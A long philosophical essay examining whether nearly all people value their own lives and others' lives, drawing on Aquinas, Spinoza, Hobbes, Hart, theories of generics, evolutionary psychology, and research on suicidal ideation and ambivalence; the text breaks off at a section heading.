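# Do people universally value their own lives and the lives of others? Suicide, psychopathy and ascetic life as counterexamples

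## The claim that everyone values life, and what its words mean

The belief that people value life is one of the most common beliefs about human nature. Most people want to go on living, and most grieve when someone they love dies. Philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, some AI researchers have generalised from facts like these to the claim that practically everyone values their own life and the lives of others. Thomas Aquinas used the claim to argue against suicide, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used it to explain why legal systems everywhere restrict killing, and Thomas Hobbes based a theory of government on the part about valuing one's own life. But there are obvious possible exceptions. Some people want to die. Some people with psychopathy, a personality pattern with little empathy or guilt, seem not to care whether others live. Ascetics and hermits give up comforts or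 company that most people would count among their reasons for living.

The claim that everyone values life combines two claims. The self-regarding claim is that nearly all people value their own continued life, and the other-regarding claim is that nearly all people value the lives of at least some other people. Writers often assert both together, but neither entails the other, so evidence against one is not by itself evidence against the other. A man may look after his own health carefully and not care who else lives or dies. A mother in a deep depression may want to die and still love her children, and may even believe, wrongly, that they would do better without her. If 95 people in every 100 valued their own lives and 95 valued the lives of some others, as few as 90 might do both, because the exceptions could be different people.

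### Survival as an aim

The oldest argument that everyone values their own life treats self-preservation as something people share with everything else that exists. Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, thought that human reason recognises as good whatever human beings naturally tend towards, and he sorted those tendencies into three levels. People share with all things a tendency to stay in existence, and with other animals a tendency to mate and raise young. As rational beings, they also tend to seek the truth about God and to live in society. He used the first tendency in *Whether it is lawful to kill oneself*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, where he argued that everything naturally loves itself, and so keeps itself in being and resists decay as far as it can. He concluded that suicide goes against nature, and added that it also wrongs the community and God.

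Aquinas knew that people kill themselves. He held that a person can act against an inclination, so a suicide does not show that the inclination was missing. This makes his version of the claim very hard to refute, but it also means that the claim predicts less than it first seems to. Following Aristotle, he called death the worst evil of this life, and concluded that nobody should choose it to escape the others. But he did not think that life outranks everything, and he counted it as courage to accept death at someone else's hands for the sake of virtue.

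Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, tried to prove a similar thesis in his *Ethics* (1677). His word for the tendency is *conatus*, Latin for striving, and the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Individual things express, each in its own definite way, the power by which God exists and acts.
2. The definition of a thing lays down what the thing is and contains nothing that would abolish it, so only an outside cause can destroy it.
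3. Two things that can destroy each other cannot belong to the same subject, since the subject would then contain its own destroyer.
4. Therefore each thing, as far as it can and as far as it is "in itself", strives to persist in its being.

Spinoza then identified this striving with the thing's essence. He held that it has no built-in time limit, and that the human mind is conscious of its own striving.

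Critics have mostly attacked the last step. Jonathan Bennett called the derivation "irreparably faulty". A thing may contain nothing destructive to it and still not resist whatever would destroy it. Viljanen, in *On the Derivation and Meaning of Spinoza's Conatus Doctrine*, replies that the resistance comes from the premise about God's power, which Bennett thought played no part in the proof. If things are active by nature, they already have some power to resist. That may well save the proof within Spinoza's system, but it won't help anyone who doubts that people and tables express divine power. Even a sound proof would cover only what a thing does to the extent that outside causes don't interfere. Spinoza attributed suicide to outside causes, so no number of people who want to die could count against the thesis.

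Hobbes made a bolder claim about human beings in *De Cive* (1651), where he wrote that every man shuns death by an impulsion of nature no weaker than the one that makes a stone fall. He argued that nobody deserves blame for what he cannot help doing, so everyone has a right to defend his life. A right to the end brings with it a right to the means, and each person must judge for himself which means he needs. Where there is no government, he concluded, everyone has a right to everything, and the result is a war of all against all. In *Leviathan*, he also put fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace.

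In the *Leviathan* chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes argued that a promise not to resist one's killer can never bind, and that everyone knows this. His evidence was that states send armed guards with condemned criminals, even though, on his theory, those criminals consented to the law that condemns them. The guards are decent evidence that most people will fight for their lives when somebody tries to take them, but not that people want to live on any terms. Hobbes partly conceded this when he wrote in the same chapter that people give up rights to secure their lives and the means of preserving life so "as not to be weary of it".

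Hart wanted to keep the practical use of the claim without its metaphysics. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he set aside the old idea that people desire survival because it is their proper end. Calling survival a human goal may mean only that people do desire it, which is a "mere contingent fact" that could have been otherwise. He still thought this fact was well established. The overwhelming majority wish to live even in great misery, and ordinary words like danger, harm, need and cure would lose their point without that wish. Food remains a human need even when someone refuses it because he wishes to die.

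From there, Hart drew conclusions about the content of law. People are vulnerable to attack, roughly equal in strength, limited in their altruism, short of resources, and imperfect in understanding and willpower. If such people want to survive, any lasting society they form will have some rules against violence, some form of property, some way of making promises binding, and some sanctions for those who would take the benefits of the rules while breaking them. Hart called this the minimum content of natural law. The argument assumes that people wish to survive. Hart defended this assumption partly on the ground that anyone who asks how people should live together is asking about arrangements for continued existence, not for "a suicide club".

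This choice of topic sets the exceptions aside, which seems fair in a theory of law, but it leaves open how many there are and what they are like. Hart's version is still the one most worth testing. Aquinas's inclination and Spinoza's striving are compatible with almost any behaviour. Hobbes's comparison to a falling stone, if he meant it literally, fails as soon as one person calmly chooses to die. Hart's claim is about what most people want most of the time, so it could be false, but a single counterexample would not refute it.

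### The lives of other people

Aquinas also made a strong claim about how people value others. In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, he wrote that it is natural to all people to love one another. As evidence, he said that people help even strangers by a sort of instinct, calling a traveller back from a wrong turning or lifting him up after a fall, as though everyone were kin. Most readers will recognise this behaviour, but both kinds of help take very little effort. They suggest that people would rather strangers came to no harm, and leave it unclear how much anyone would give up to prevent it.

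Hobbes saw vanity in human company. In *De Cive*, he wrote that partners in trade care about the business, and that people who meet for pleasure spend the time criticising whoever is absent. He also argued that if people loved others simply as human beings, they would love everyone equally, since everyone is equally human. Instead, he said, they prefer those who bring them honour or profit. He concluded that large and lasting societies began in mutual fear rather than good will.

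This objection has some force against Aquinas's wording, but it does not refute the weaker claim that nearly everyone values the lives of *some* other people. A father who loves his own daughter and no other child still loves her, however unequal his love is. To explain that love away, Hobbes needed the further premise that people seek company only for gain or glory. He derived it largely from definitions, on which whatever a man wills seems good to him, and whatever seems good is pleasant either to his senses or to his opinion of himself. But something can seem good *to* the father without being good *for* him, such as his daughter's long life after his own death.

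Hart's view lies between these two. He argued that rules of mutual restraint would be impossible among devils and unnecessary among angels. People do care, apart from self-interest, whether others survive, but their altruism is "limited in range and intermittent". As an example of how narrow that range can be, Hart observed that members of the dominant group in a slave-owning society may be morally sensitive to one another yet lose all sense that the slaves are human beings.

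Some AI researchers now start from claims of this kind when they ask what values a machine should have. In *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, Hou and Green (2023) put human survival first among five values for AI systems to serve, and cite Aquinas in support. They apply the values to groups, so not every individual has to live by all five.

The main alternative to writing such a list by hand is value learning, in which an AI system works out what people value from their behaviour, words or judgements. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses two techniques for this. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's behaviour, assumes it is the best choice by some unknown standard, and looks for a reward function (a numerical score for situations and actions)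 that would make it so. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the system learns from comparisons that mark one course of action as better than another. A related paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes implementations of value learning as still scarce. The basic difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. It is also unclear which state of a person such a system should look for, because "value" can refer to several.

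### What it is to value a life

Does a fifty-year-old woman value her life if she has smoked a pack a day since she was twenty, but fears death and wishes she could stop?

In the thinnest sense, she values her life, and so does a mouse. She jumps back from a passing car before she has time to think, and she gasps when she cannot get her breath. This sense, a reflex or drive to avoid death, best fits Hobbes's comparison with the stone. It requires no thoughts about life, and it can persist in someone who no longer wants to live.

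A momentary desire is conscious, but it comes and goes. The night before a chest scan, the smoker lies awake, wanting to live more than she wants anything else. The next afternoon the scan is clear, and she wants a cigarette. It would be odd to conclude that she has stopped valuing her life.

Perhaps her choices are a better guide. Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, and by that test she values cigarettes more than the years of life she will probably lose to them. Yet she also wears a seat belt and takes her blood pressure tablets. An observer can infer something from her choices about the rate at which she trades life against other things, but little about why. Her pack a day has at least three possible explanations. She may care little about reaching old age, she may care a great deal but give distant years little weight, or she may care a great deal but be unable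 to quit. Inverse reinforcement learning in its basic form, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe it, assumes that the person acts optimally, which rules out the third explanation. Spinoza allowed for it, writing that people torn between contrary emotions often "see the better and follow the worse".

Lasting care is a pattern that shows over months and years in what a person worries about, notices, plans for and would be sorry to lose. By this measure, the smoker seems to care about her life much more than her shopping suggests. She has kept every screening appointment for a decade, is saving for a retirement she means to see, and has a recurring fear of dying.

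A person reflectively endorses an attitude when she thinks it over and sides with it. A smoker who wants to quit endorses her wish to live and rejects her craving. Her wish to stop smoking is a wish about her own wants. Care and endorsement usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. A monk may notice that he clings to life and regard the clinging as a fault. Someone with depression may judge that her life is worth living but feel nothing about it.

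For both claims, "valuing" something is best defined as caring about it in a lasting way and endorsing that care. By this definition, the smoker values her life even though she is shortening it. Spinoza would have objected to treating endorsement as separate from desire. He held that people call a thing good because they desire it, and never desire it because they judge it good, so the smoker's considered judgement would be one more desire, perhaps a steadier one. The definition is compatible with this view, because endorsement requires only that she side with her care for her life when she reflects, whether or not she first judged her life to be good.

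A person may value her life for its own sake, which philosophers call final value, or for what it brings, which they call instrumental value. The smoker wants to see her grandchildren grow up, which sounds instrumental. A rough test is to imagine the benefits gone and ask whether she would want ten more years if she had to spend all of them unconscious. Many people would answer no for themselves, and it would be strange to tell them that they had never valued their lives. The self-regarding claim can count people who value their lives for what is in them. It doesn't require Spinoza's stronger view that nobody preserves his being for the sake of anything else.

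The claim that people value the lives of others needs a stricter reading. It has to mean that nearly everyone cares whether certain other people live, even when they gain nothing by it. The smoker cares about her grandchildren in this way, since she wants them to outlive her. A slave owner, by contrast, may take good care of his slaves because they are worth money, and Hart noted that a slave society may treat the killing of a slave as merely a waste of resources or an offence against the master. If instrumental value were enough, the claim would be true of that slave owner and of Hobbes's traders, and it would hardly be worth stating.

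A person can also value life without valuing it above all else. The smoker gives up some of her expected years for cigarettes, and Aquinas's martyr gives up all of his for virtue, but both may still value their lives. The martyr's courage would make little sense if he didn't care about the life he was giving up. Such deaths therefore count against the claim that everyone values life above all else, which is much stronger than the self-regarding claim.

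The supposed exceptions challenge different senses of valuing life. A suicidal crisis most directly concerns momentary desire and choice, and whether the person has also lost lasting care for their life is a separate question. People who calmly decide to die after long thought are a harder case for the self-regarding claim, because they seem not to endorse continuing to live. Psychopathy mainly challenges the other-regarding claim in the senses of lasting care and final value, since a person with little feeling for others may still find them useful. Ascetics who fast or seek hardship plainly don't put life above everything else, and some would reject their own attachment to it. Hermits' choices are hard to interpret, because someone who chooses to live away from other people may still care a great deal whether those people live.

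## What "near-universal" asserts and what would refute it

People who say that everyone values life have usually heard of suicide, so they probably don't mean that there are no exceptions at all. They could mean several weaker things, though, and a single exception affects each of them differently. Take the self-regarding claim:

- Every human being values their own life. One exception refutes this.
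- Almost every human being values their own life. One exception adds one to a count, and the claim fails only if the count gets too high.
- Human beings value their own lives, in the way that tigers have stripes. Linguists call a general statement without "all" or "most" a generic. It can stay true despite exceptions, as the one about tigers survives the occasional white tiger without stripes.
- Valuing one's own life belongs to the human form of life, as having four legs belongs to the cat's. An exception leaves the statement true and counts as a defect in the individual.

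The claim that people value the lives of others can be read in the same four ways. Hobbes wrote of "every man", and Hart of an overwhelming majority. Aquinas came closest to the form-of-life reading, since he thought that a person who kills himself acts against an inclination he still has. Everyday statements about what people are like are mostly generic.

### Counting exceptions

The universal reading fails even without considering suicide, because newborns and people in permanent comas cannot endorse anything and so don't count as valuing their lives. Restricting the claim to people who are able to reflect removes those cases, but a single adult who has thought it over and would rather not live still refutes it. Hobbes needed something close to this reading, because he argued that a promise not to resist one's killer could *never* bind.

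The counting reading is much harder to refute. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the world's 8 billion people do not value their own lives. That is 80 million people, but the claim still holds for the other 99%. A long list of exceptions therefore proves very little unless we know what share of the population it represents.

The share of people who don't value their lives depends on the period covered. Suppose that at any moment 1% of people don't value their lives, that each episode lasts a month, and that nobody has two in the same year. Then 12% of people will go through such an episode in a year. So it could be true that nearly everyone values their life today, but doubtful that nearly everyone does so all year round.

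Rare exceptions are also hard to count. If 1% of people were exceptions, a researcher who interviewed 300 people would still have about a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of finding none, so finding none would not rule out that rate. Measurement errors can distort the estimate more than small samples do. A questionnaire might identify 90% of the real exceptions and wrongly flag 2% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, 100 of them real exceptions, it would flag 90 correctly and 198 by mistake. The survey would report a rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true one, and more than two-thirds of the people it flagged would in fact value their lives.

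### Tigers, ducks and ticks

Generics have a much looser connection with numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* reports that people accept "ducks lay eggs", though only mature females do, and "ticks carry Lyme disease", though only about 1% of ticks carry it. Yet they reject "humans are right-handed", which is true of more than 90% of humans. *Moral Principles as Generics* (Thakral 2022) characterizes generics as tolerating counterexamples and giving no information about how many cases have to fit. For example, "tigers have stripes" doesn't answer the question of how many tigers have stripes.

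The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has offered an explanation of why people accept the generic about ticks but reject "humans are right-handed". She has argued that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, which depends on more than frequency. People accept a generic on fewer cases if the property is dangerous or seems characteristic of the kind. Leslie also suggested that it matters how the exceptions differ. An uninfected tick just lacks the infection, whereas a left-handed person has a definite alternative property, which "humans are right-handed" seems to leave out.

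If that is right, indifference and hostility to life are different sorts of exception. A man who barely cares whether he lives resembles the uninfected tick. A woman who wants to die is more like the left-hander, and it would take fewer people like her to make "people value their own lives" sound false. The same would go for people who want others dead, compared with people who don't care about them. Leslie's suggestion about exceptions fits the examples well, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it still needs more testing.

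People accept generic statements on weak evidence and then draw strong conclusions from them. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman showed this in 2010 with unfamiliar kinds of animal. When told what percentage of the animals had some property, people often accepted the generic at 50%, 30% or even 10%. When given the generic instead and asked how common the property was, they often estimated as high as 100%. In other experiments, adults tended to accept "all ducks lay eggs" while knowing that male ducks don't. Aquinas may have made a similar mistake when he inferred that all people love one another from the fact that strangers help a lost traveller.

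Some generics are reminders of how to behave rather than descriptions of what people do. "Friends don't let friends drive drunk" became a slogan because some people did let their friends drive drunk. "People look out for one another" can be used in the same way, and someone who uses it like that won't withdraw it on hearing about a murder.

### Exceptions as defects

Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, explains the form-of-life reading with a story about a jellyfish expert. On a distant reef, the expert finds a small jelly with too many mouths and very short tentacles, and takes it for a deformed cross jelly, a familiar species, perhaps damaged by pollution. But the reef is full of them, and so is another reef many miles to the south, beyond the reach of any such pollution. The expert decides that this is a new species, names it the umbrella jelly, and begins a monograph on it.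 The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles and lays hundreds of eggs. The egg becomes a polyp, and the polyp becomes a medusa, the adult form.

Thompson calls such statements natural-historical judgements. They describe neither averages nor what usually happens, since 144 is probably not the average number of tentacles on adult umbrella jellies, and only a tiny fraction of the eggs become adults. Thompson took this point from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose example was that human beings have 32 teeth. As Eckert (2025) describes Anscombe's view, such a generality can characterise a form of life without holding for most of a population. It also provides the norm that gives words like "defect", "disease" and "damage" their meaning, so an umbrella jelly with 143 tentacles counts as missing one.

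Philippa Foot applied the idea to character and choice in *Natural Goodness* (2001). A wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt is defective as a wolf, and Foot thought that people's wills could be defective in much the same sense. A person who cared about nobody would plausibly be defective in this way. On this reading, the number of exceptions doesn't matter, because even if half of humanity stopped caring about anyone, a defender could still say that those people were defective.

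Thompson's own story suggests that the form-of-life reading is still open to evidence. The expert mistakenly called the first jelly deformed, when it was sound apart from a few broken tentacles. The expert's mind changed because the odd features kept turning up without any common source of damage, and they fitted together into a way of living. No one can reassign hermits to a new species, but a defender of the form-of-life reading can still ask a similar question about them. If people who live alone turn up in many societies and their lives are coherent, perhaps the natural history of human beings should include more than one way of living, just as a natural history of ants has to describe both workers and queens.

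Thompson also offers a positive test, which is that the statements in a natural history must explain one another. Both claims about valuing life do fairly well on it. Concern for one's own life helps to explain why people store food and go to doctors. Concern for at least some others is even harder to leave out, because a human infant dies without years of care. But a biologist describing human life might also write that humans make war on their neighbours, which recurs just as reliably and can serve a group's interests, and Foot would hardly have called a pacifist defective. So a defender needs some principle for deciding which recurring behaviour sets a standard, and recurrence plus usefulness doesn't seem to be enough.

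### The argument from sexual reproduction

There is also an argument from genetics that people must be alike in their basic psychology. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, set it out. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides helped to found evolutionary psychology, which explains mental capacities by the problems they solved for human ancestors. Their argument runs like this:

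1. A complex adaptation, such as an eye or a mechanism for choosing a mate, needs many genes working together, often hundreds or thousands.
2. Sexual reproduction gives each child a random half of each parent's genes, so over the generations it breaks up any particular combination.
3. If some people carried the genes for a complex adaptation and others lacked them, most children would inherit only part of the set, and part of the set would not build a working mechanism.
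4. So natural selection can build and maintain a complex adaptation only from genes that nearly everyone carries.
5. People of the same sex and age should therefore share nearly the same functional design. Inherited differences should mostly be differences of degree, or the work of a simple switch that activates one of several programs everyone has.

Sex is their example of a switch. A single gene on the Y chromosome starts male development, but the instructions for building a male are in other genes, which women also carry. Stomachs illustrate differences of degree, since they vary in size, shape and acidity but are all still stomachs. Some people may likewise have inherited a lower threshold for anger than others, although everyone has the same mechanism for it.

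Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) illustrates the argument with a hypothetical adaptation that needs six genes, each found independently in 10% of the population. The chance that one person has all six is one in a million. Yudkowsky concludes that complex adaptations in a sexually reproducing species are necessarily universal, apart from single mutations that disable a mechanism. The only lasting exception he allows is a difference between the sexes.

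The requirement gets strict when an adaptation needs many genes. If it needs 100 genes, each simply present or absent, and 99% of people carry each one, only about 37% of people will have the full set. For 99% to have the full set, about 99.99% would have to carry each gene.

This makes it unlikely that some people are born with an entirely different set of motives, but it doesn't show that everyone values life. Tooby and Cosmides were writing about mechanisms, and a mechanism may never be activated. They suggest that practically everyone has a capacity for sexual jealousy, much as practically everyone has a pancreas, but that a person whose jealousy has never been triggered will never have felt jealous. By the same reasoning, a man could have all the mechanisms for loving a child and never love anyone, because a lot has to happen between inheriting the genes and developing lasting care that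 he endorses.

Natural selection also does not favour long life for its own sake. Tooby and Cosmides define the biological function of an adaptation as promoting reproduction by the individual or the individual's relatives, and they explicitly distinguish this from promoting happiness or long life. Selection would favour fear of death to the extent that fearful people left more descendants, but it would also favour a parent who runs into a burning house to save a child. The argument therefore supports a strong but conditional concern for one's own life better than it supports Spinoza's striving to persist.

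### Rare types and moving targets

Critics have mostly challenged the inference from "complex" to "universal". Under frequency-dependent selection, a variant does better the rarer it is, so it can persist indefinitely without taking over. The standard illustration has two strategies for contests over food. Hawks fight until one of them is hurt, while doves share with other doves and retreat from hawks. If the food is worth 2 points and an injury subtracts 10, two hawks average −4 each, two doves get 1 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets the whole 2. When hawks are rare, they mostly meet doves and do well, but when they are common, they mostly injure each other. The two strategies do equally well when 20% of the population are hawks, and selection keeps the proportion there.

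A commenter called razib suggested under Yudkowsky's post that many low-frequency personality types might be playing such games with one another. Tooby and Cosmides had already accepted that alternative social strategies may well exist, and denied only that large sets of different genes could specify them. Instead, a single genetic switch or a cue from the environment would have to turn on a rare strategy. They expected cues to be more common, because a child who can respond to its surroundings will usually do better than one whose genes fixed its strategy at conception.

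Another commenter disputed Yudkowsky's premise that a gene must become nearly universal before a second gene that depends on it has much of an advantage. If 20% of the population carry the first gene, the second has a fifth of the advantage it would have if everyone did. It can still spread, though more slowly, as long as it doesn't harm people without the first gene. This weakens the claim that complex adaptations are "necessarily universal", but it hardly makes a hundred-gene adaptation in a small minority likely.

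Differences of degree seem to deserve more attention than either side gave them. If concern for others varies continuously, as height does, everyone may have the same mechanism, and a few people may still have too little concern to ever affect what they do. Those people would be exceptions to the other-regarding claim, but under the genetic argument they would count as variations on a common design.

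The philosopher of biology David Hull had a more basic objection. In *On Human Nature* (1986), he argued that a species is a lineage, a branch of the tree of descent, and has no essence. People are human because of their ancestry, and no trait is required for membership. Variation is normal in a species, and if a trait happens to be universal, that is a temporary accident. For example, no blood group is the standard human one from which the others deviate. Hull was also uneasy about basing human rights on the idea that everyone is essentially the same.

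Edouard Machery replied in *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008) with a weaker notion of human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have because of the evolution of their species. Walking on two legs is part of human nature in this sense, but the belief that water is wet isn't, even if everybody holds it, because people learn it. A property can belong to human nature without being universal or unique to humans, and a person who lacks it is no less human.

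This seems enough to defend the counting reading against Hull, and it adds a claim about causes to the percentage. But it doesn't support the idea that exceptions are defects. Machery's notion only describes what most people are like, so a defender of Foot has to look elsewhere for a standard of what people ought to be like.

### When no case could count against the claim

Suppose someone claims that everyone values their own life, and a friend mentions a man who wants to die. The speaker replies that the man is ill, but the only evidence given for the illness is that he wants to die. If the speaker excludes people on these grounds, no case can refute the claim, because it reduces to the tautology that everyone who values their life values their life.

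The word "normal" makes it easy to define away counterexamples without noticing. Tooby and Cosmides write of features shared by "all normal members of the species", which is harmless if there is a separate way to tell who is normal. There is one for people missing a pancreas, but there may not be one for people who lack concern for others, and psychiatrists define psychopathy partly by low empathy. "Everyone cares about other people, except psychopaths" is therefore partly true by definition.

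Defenders of the near-universal claim can attribute a man's wish to die to depression and still leave the claim open to refutation. The standard American psychiatric manual requires at least five of nine symptoms for a diagnosis of major depression. Recurrent thoughts of death are only one of the nine, so a doctor can often make the diagnosis from others, such as changes in sleep, appetite and concentration. If depression is hiding the man's concern for life, that concern should return when the depression lifts. The explanation is wrong if he recovers in every other respect and still calmly prefers to die.

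People correctly diagnosed as ill still count in a claim about all people. "Nearly all healthy people value their lives" is a narrower claim than "nearly all people do", and anyone who makes the narrower claim instead should say how many people it leaves out. If 5% of people are ill in the relevant way, and 99% of the rest value their lives, the evidence shows only that at least 94% of all people do.

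Calling exceptions "not really human" is worse. Thompson's expert had evidence of a separate species. Nobody has such evidence about people with psychopathy or people who want to die, and if Hull is right about descent, studying their attitudes could not provide it. Denying that the exceptions are human in order to protect a generalisation repeats the mistake of Hart's slave owners, who lost all sense that their slaves were human beings and so had less trouble with their consciences.

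### A fair test

Settling what would count as an exception before looking at the cases avoids these problems. An exception to the claim that people value their own lives would be a person who, for a long period such as a year, shows no concern to go on living and endorses that indifference on reflection. Neither one night of despair nor a martyr's death would qualify.

An exception to the claim that people value the lives of others would be a person to whom nobody else's life matters except for what it brings him. That is a demanding standard. A gangster who has had ten people killed but nurses his dying mother out of love is not an exception. To show that someone is an exception, an investigator would have to show that he doesn't value anyone else's life for its own sake, including his mother's.

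The count should include everyone who can reflect, whether ill or well. "Nearly all" also needs a figure. A threshold of 95% seems reasonable, and 90% or 99% would also be defensible, as long as researchers choose the figure before seeing the results.

We have to measure everyone's attitudes the same way. What people say about their attitudes, what they do, and what they say a year later can all differ, which makes it easy to choose whichever evidence suits the theory. If we don't count a monk's statement that he is indifferent to his own life until his conduct bears it out, we shouldn't count an ordinary person's statement that she cares about strangers until hers does.

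## Wanting to die in a crisis

The simplest argument against the self-regarding claim starts from the fact that some people want to die:

1. Some people want to die.
2. Anyone who wants to die does not value their own life.
3. So some people do not value their own lives.
4. So it is false that nearly all people value their own lives.

Some people want to die, but a claim about nearly all people allows for exceptions. With the threshold at 95%, the argument against the claim works only if more than one person in twenty wants to die. It also assumes that someone who wants to die can't also value their life. But valuing something means caring about it in a lasting way and endorsing that care, while a want can come and go within an afternoon. People in a suicidal crisis are the best test of this assumption. Those who decide calmly after long thought, as some people who ask for assisted dying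 do, are a different case.

### How many people want to die

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, the latest year its global figures cover. This was up from 703,000 in 2019, although the age-standardised rate fell slightly, from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000, according to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). That is roughly one person in 11,000 each year. Suicide makes up a much larger share of deaths, because few people die in any given year. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* puts that share at 1.1% in 2021 and suggests that there may be more than 20 attempts for each adult who dies by suicide.

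Many more people think about suicide than attempt it. The best cross-national figures come from the WHO World Mental Health Surveys, which Nock and colleagues used to study more than 100,000 people in 21 countries in *Cross-National Analysis of the Associations among Mental Disorders and Suicidal Behavior*. *Suicidal ideation and behavior in youth in low- and middle-income countries* reports that, in the surveys from 2001 to 2007, about 2.0% of people in high-income countries and 2.1% in other countries had suicidal ideation (thinking about, considering or planning one's own death) in a given year. About 0.3% and 0.4%, respectively, attempted suicide. Roughly 9.2% of people have suicidal thoughts at some point in their lives (Coppersmith, 2023).

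Even if nobody with suicidal ideation in a given year valued their life, the yearly figures would still leave about 98% of people who valued theirs. The lifetime figure would refute only the stronger claim that nearly everyone always values their life, from childhood to old age. Both figures are uncertain, since some people won't tell an interviewer about suicidal thoughts, and others would rather be dead but have never considered suicide.

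Adolescents are a harder case for the claim that people value their own lives. *Adolescent suicidal behaviours in 32 low- and middle-income countries* found that 16.2% of girls and 12.2% of boys reported suicidal ideation over twelve months, with national rates from 5.1% in Indonesia to 28.1% in Zambia. If a single such thought in a year showed that a teenager did not value being alive, the claim would be false of teenagers in much of the world. So the argument depends heavily on whether someone can want to die, or think about it, and still value their life.

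### A wish to live alongside the wish to die

In 1977, the psychologist Maria Kovacs and the psychiatrist Aaron Beck measured the wish to live separately from the wish to die in patients hospitalized after a suicide attempt. They suspected that many suicidal people had both wishes at once. Patients whose wish to die was stronger than their wish to live had also been more intent on dying during the attempt.

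Brown and colleagues (2005), in *The Internal Struggle Between the Wish to Die and the Wish to Live*, used the same idea to predict suicide. Between 1975 and 1995, clinicians at an outpatient clinic in Philadelphia rated both wishes in 5,814 psychiatric patients, giving 0 for no wish, 1 for a weak wish and 2 for a moderate to strong wish. The researchers subtracted the wish to live from the wish to die, so scores ran from −2 to 2. Over a median follow-up of ten years, 44 patients died by suicide. Patients who scored 2, meaning a moderate to strong wish to die and no wish to live, died by suicide at about 6.5 times the rate of the others. The score still predicted suicide after the researchers allowed for depression, earlier attempts and other known risks.

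Lowering the cut-off to include patients who scored 1 reduced the ratio to 2.7. One would expect this if even a weak wish to live offers some protection, although a patient could also score 1 by having a weak wish to die and no wish to live. A score of 0 is even more ambiguous, because it covers both patients who strongly want to live and to die and patients who want neither. This difference matters for the self-regarding claim, since the first group still wants to live, while the second may be a real exception.

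Most suicidal people seem to be torn about whether to die. In *The internal suicide debate hypothesis*, Harris, McLean and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,016 people online and found that nearly all respondents at risk of suicide had debated with themselves whether to live or die. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* cites a sample of 888 people who had attempted suicide, 85.4% of whom had been ambivalent about dying. In *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality*, one young person texted a helpline, "I want to leave this world. But I don't want to die".

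But about one in seven of the 888 people reported no ambivalence, and some people use "ambivalence" to describe a less intense state. Participants in *Strategies to Stay Alive* described periods when they were neither acutely suicidal nor invested in staying alive. If such a period lasted a year and the person stood by that attitude on reflection, it would come closer to refuting the claim that people universally value their own lives than a violent inner conflict would.

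A wish to stay alive is also weaker evidence that someone values life than it seems. *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]* distinguishes reasons to live, such as wanting to be there for a daughter, from reasons not to die, such as fear of pain. A person who stays alive only out of fear has the drive to avoid death that Hobbes compared to a falling stone, but she may not care about her life in any lasting way. A person who stays alive for her daughter has a reason to live, and shows that she values someone else's life as well.

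### How long the wish lasts

*Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. Several times a day for 42 days, they used a phone app to rate how strongly they wanted to end their lives and how strongly they intended to, on scales from 0 to 10. At some points they were asked to do this every ten minutes for an hour. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average, and intent faded sooner than desire. Even in this group, most participants answered each question with 0 more often than with any other number.

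The estimated length of a severe desire to die depended heavily on how often the app sent surveys. The researchers would have estimated 9.5 hours from the widely spaced surveys alone, but the closely spaced ones brought the estimate down to 1.4 hours. Earlier researchers who surveyed people once a day or once a month could easily have mistaken a series of short episodes for one long one.

The time between thought and attempt can also be short. Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009), in *The duration of the suicidal process*, interviewed 82 patients within three days of an attempt. Nearly half said they had first thought of suicide on that occasion ten minutes or less before the attempt. Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, found a median of 30 minutes among people in India who had attempted suicide. Means Matter's *When?* cites a 2001 study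 of people who had nearly died, in which 24% had decided less than five minutes beforehand and another 47% within the hour. This is one reason getting through a few hours safely can matter so much. Anyone having such thoughts can call a crisis line or the emergency services, even if they aren't sure they want to live.

These intervals depend on memory, which a crisis may distort. ScienceAlert describes research in which people with more severe suicidal thoughts had a stronger sense of time slowing down. The interviews also could not include people who died, who may have differed from those who survived. According to *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide*, people who die by suicide have typically thought about it for weeks, months or even years, and impulsive attempts tend to involve a weaker intention to die. Deisenhammer's team likewise found stronger intent in patients with longer intervals.

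A brief wish to die that never returned would not refute the self-regarding claim, because nobody loses a lasting concern for their life and regains it within hours. But the episodes recur, and the median participant in the 2023 app study had had suicidal thoughts on 1,825 days, the equivalent of five years. In the Philadelphia clinic, the deaths came about four years after the ratings on average, so the ratings from a single interview must have reflected something that lasted, or kept returning, in at least some of the patients.

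People with recurring suicidal thoughts also have some idea of how they will feel tomorrow. Coppersmith, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Do people know how suicidal they will be?*, asked 94 adults each evening to predict their suicidal thoughts for the next day. Across 1,822 days, participants predicted the strength of their desire to die exactly on 35% of days, overestimated it on 37% and underestimated it on 27%, and the average error was small. They made these predictions in the hour or so before bed, though, so their accuracy is little evidence of what a person can foresee at the worst moment of a crisis.

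### What survivors go on to do and say

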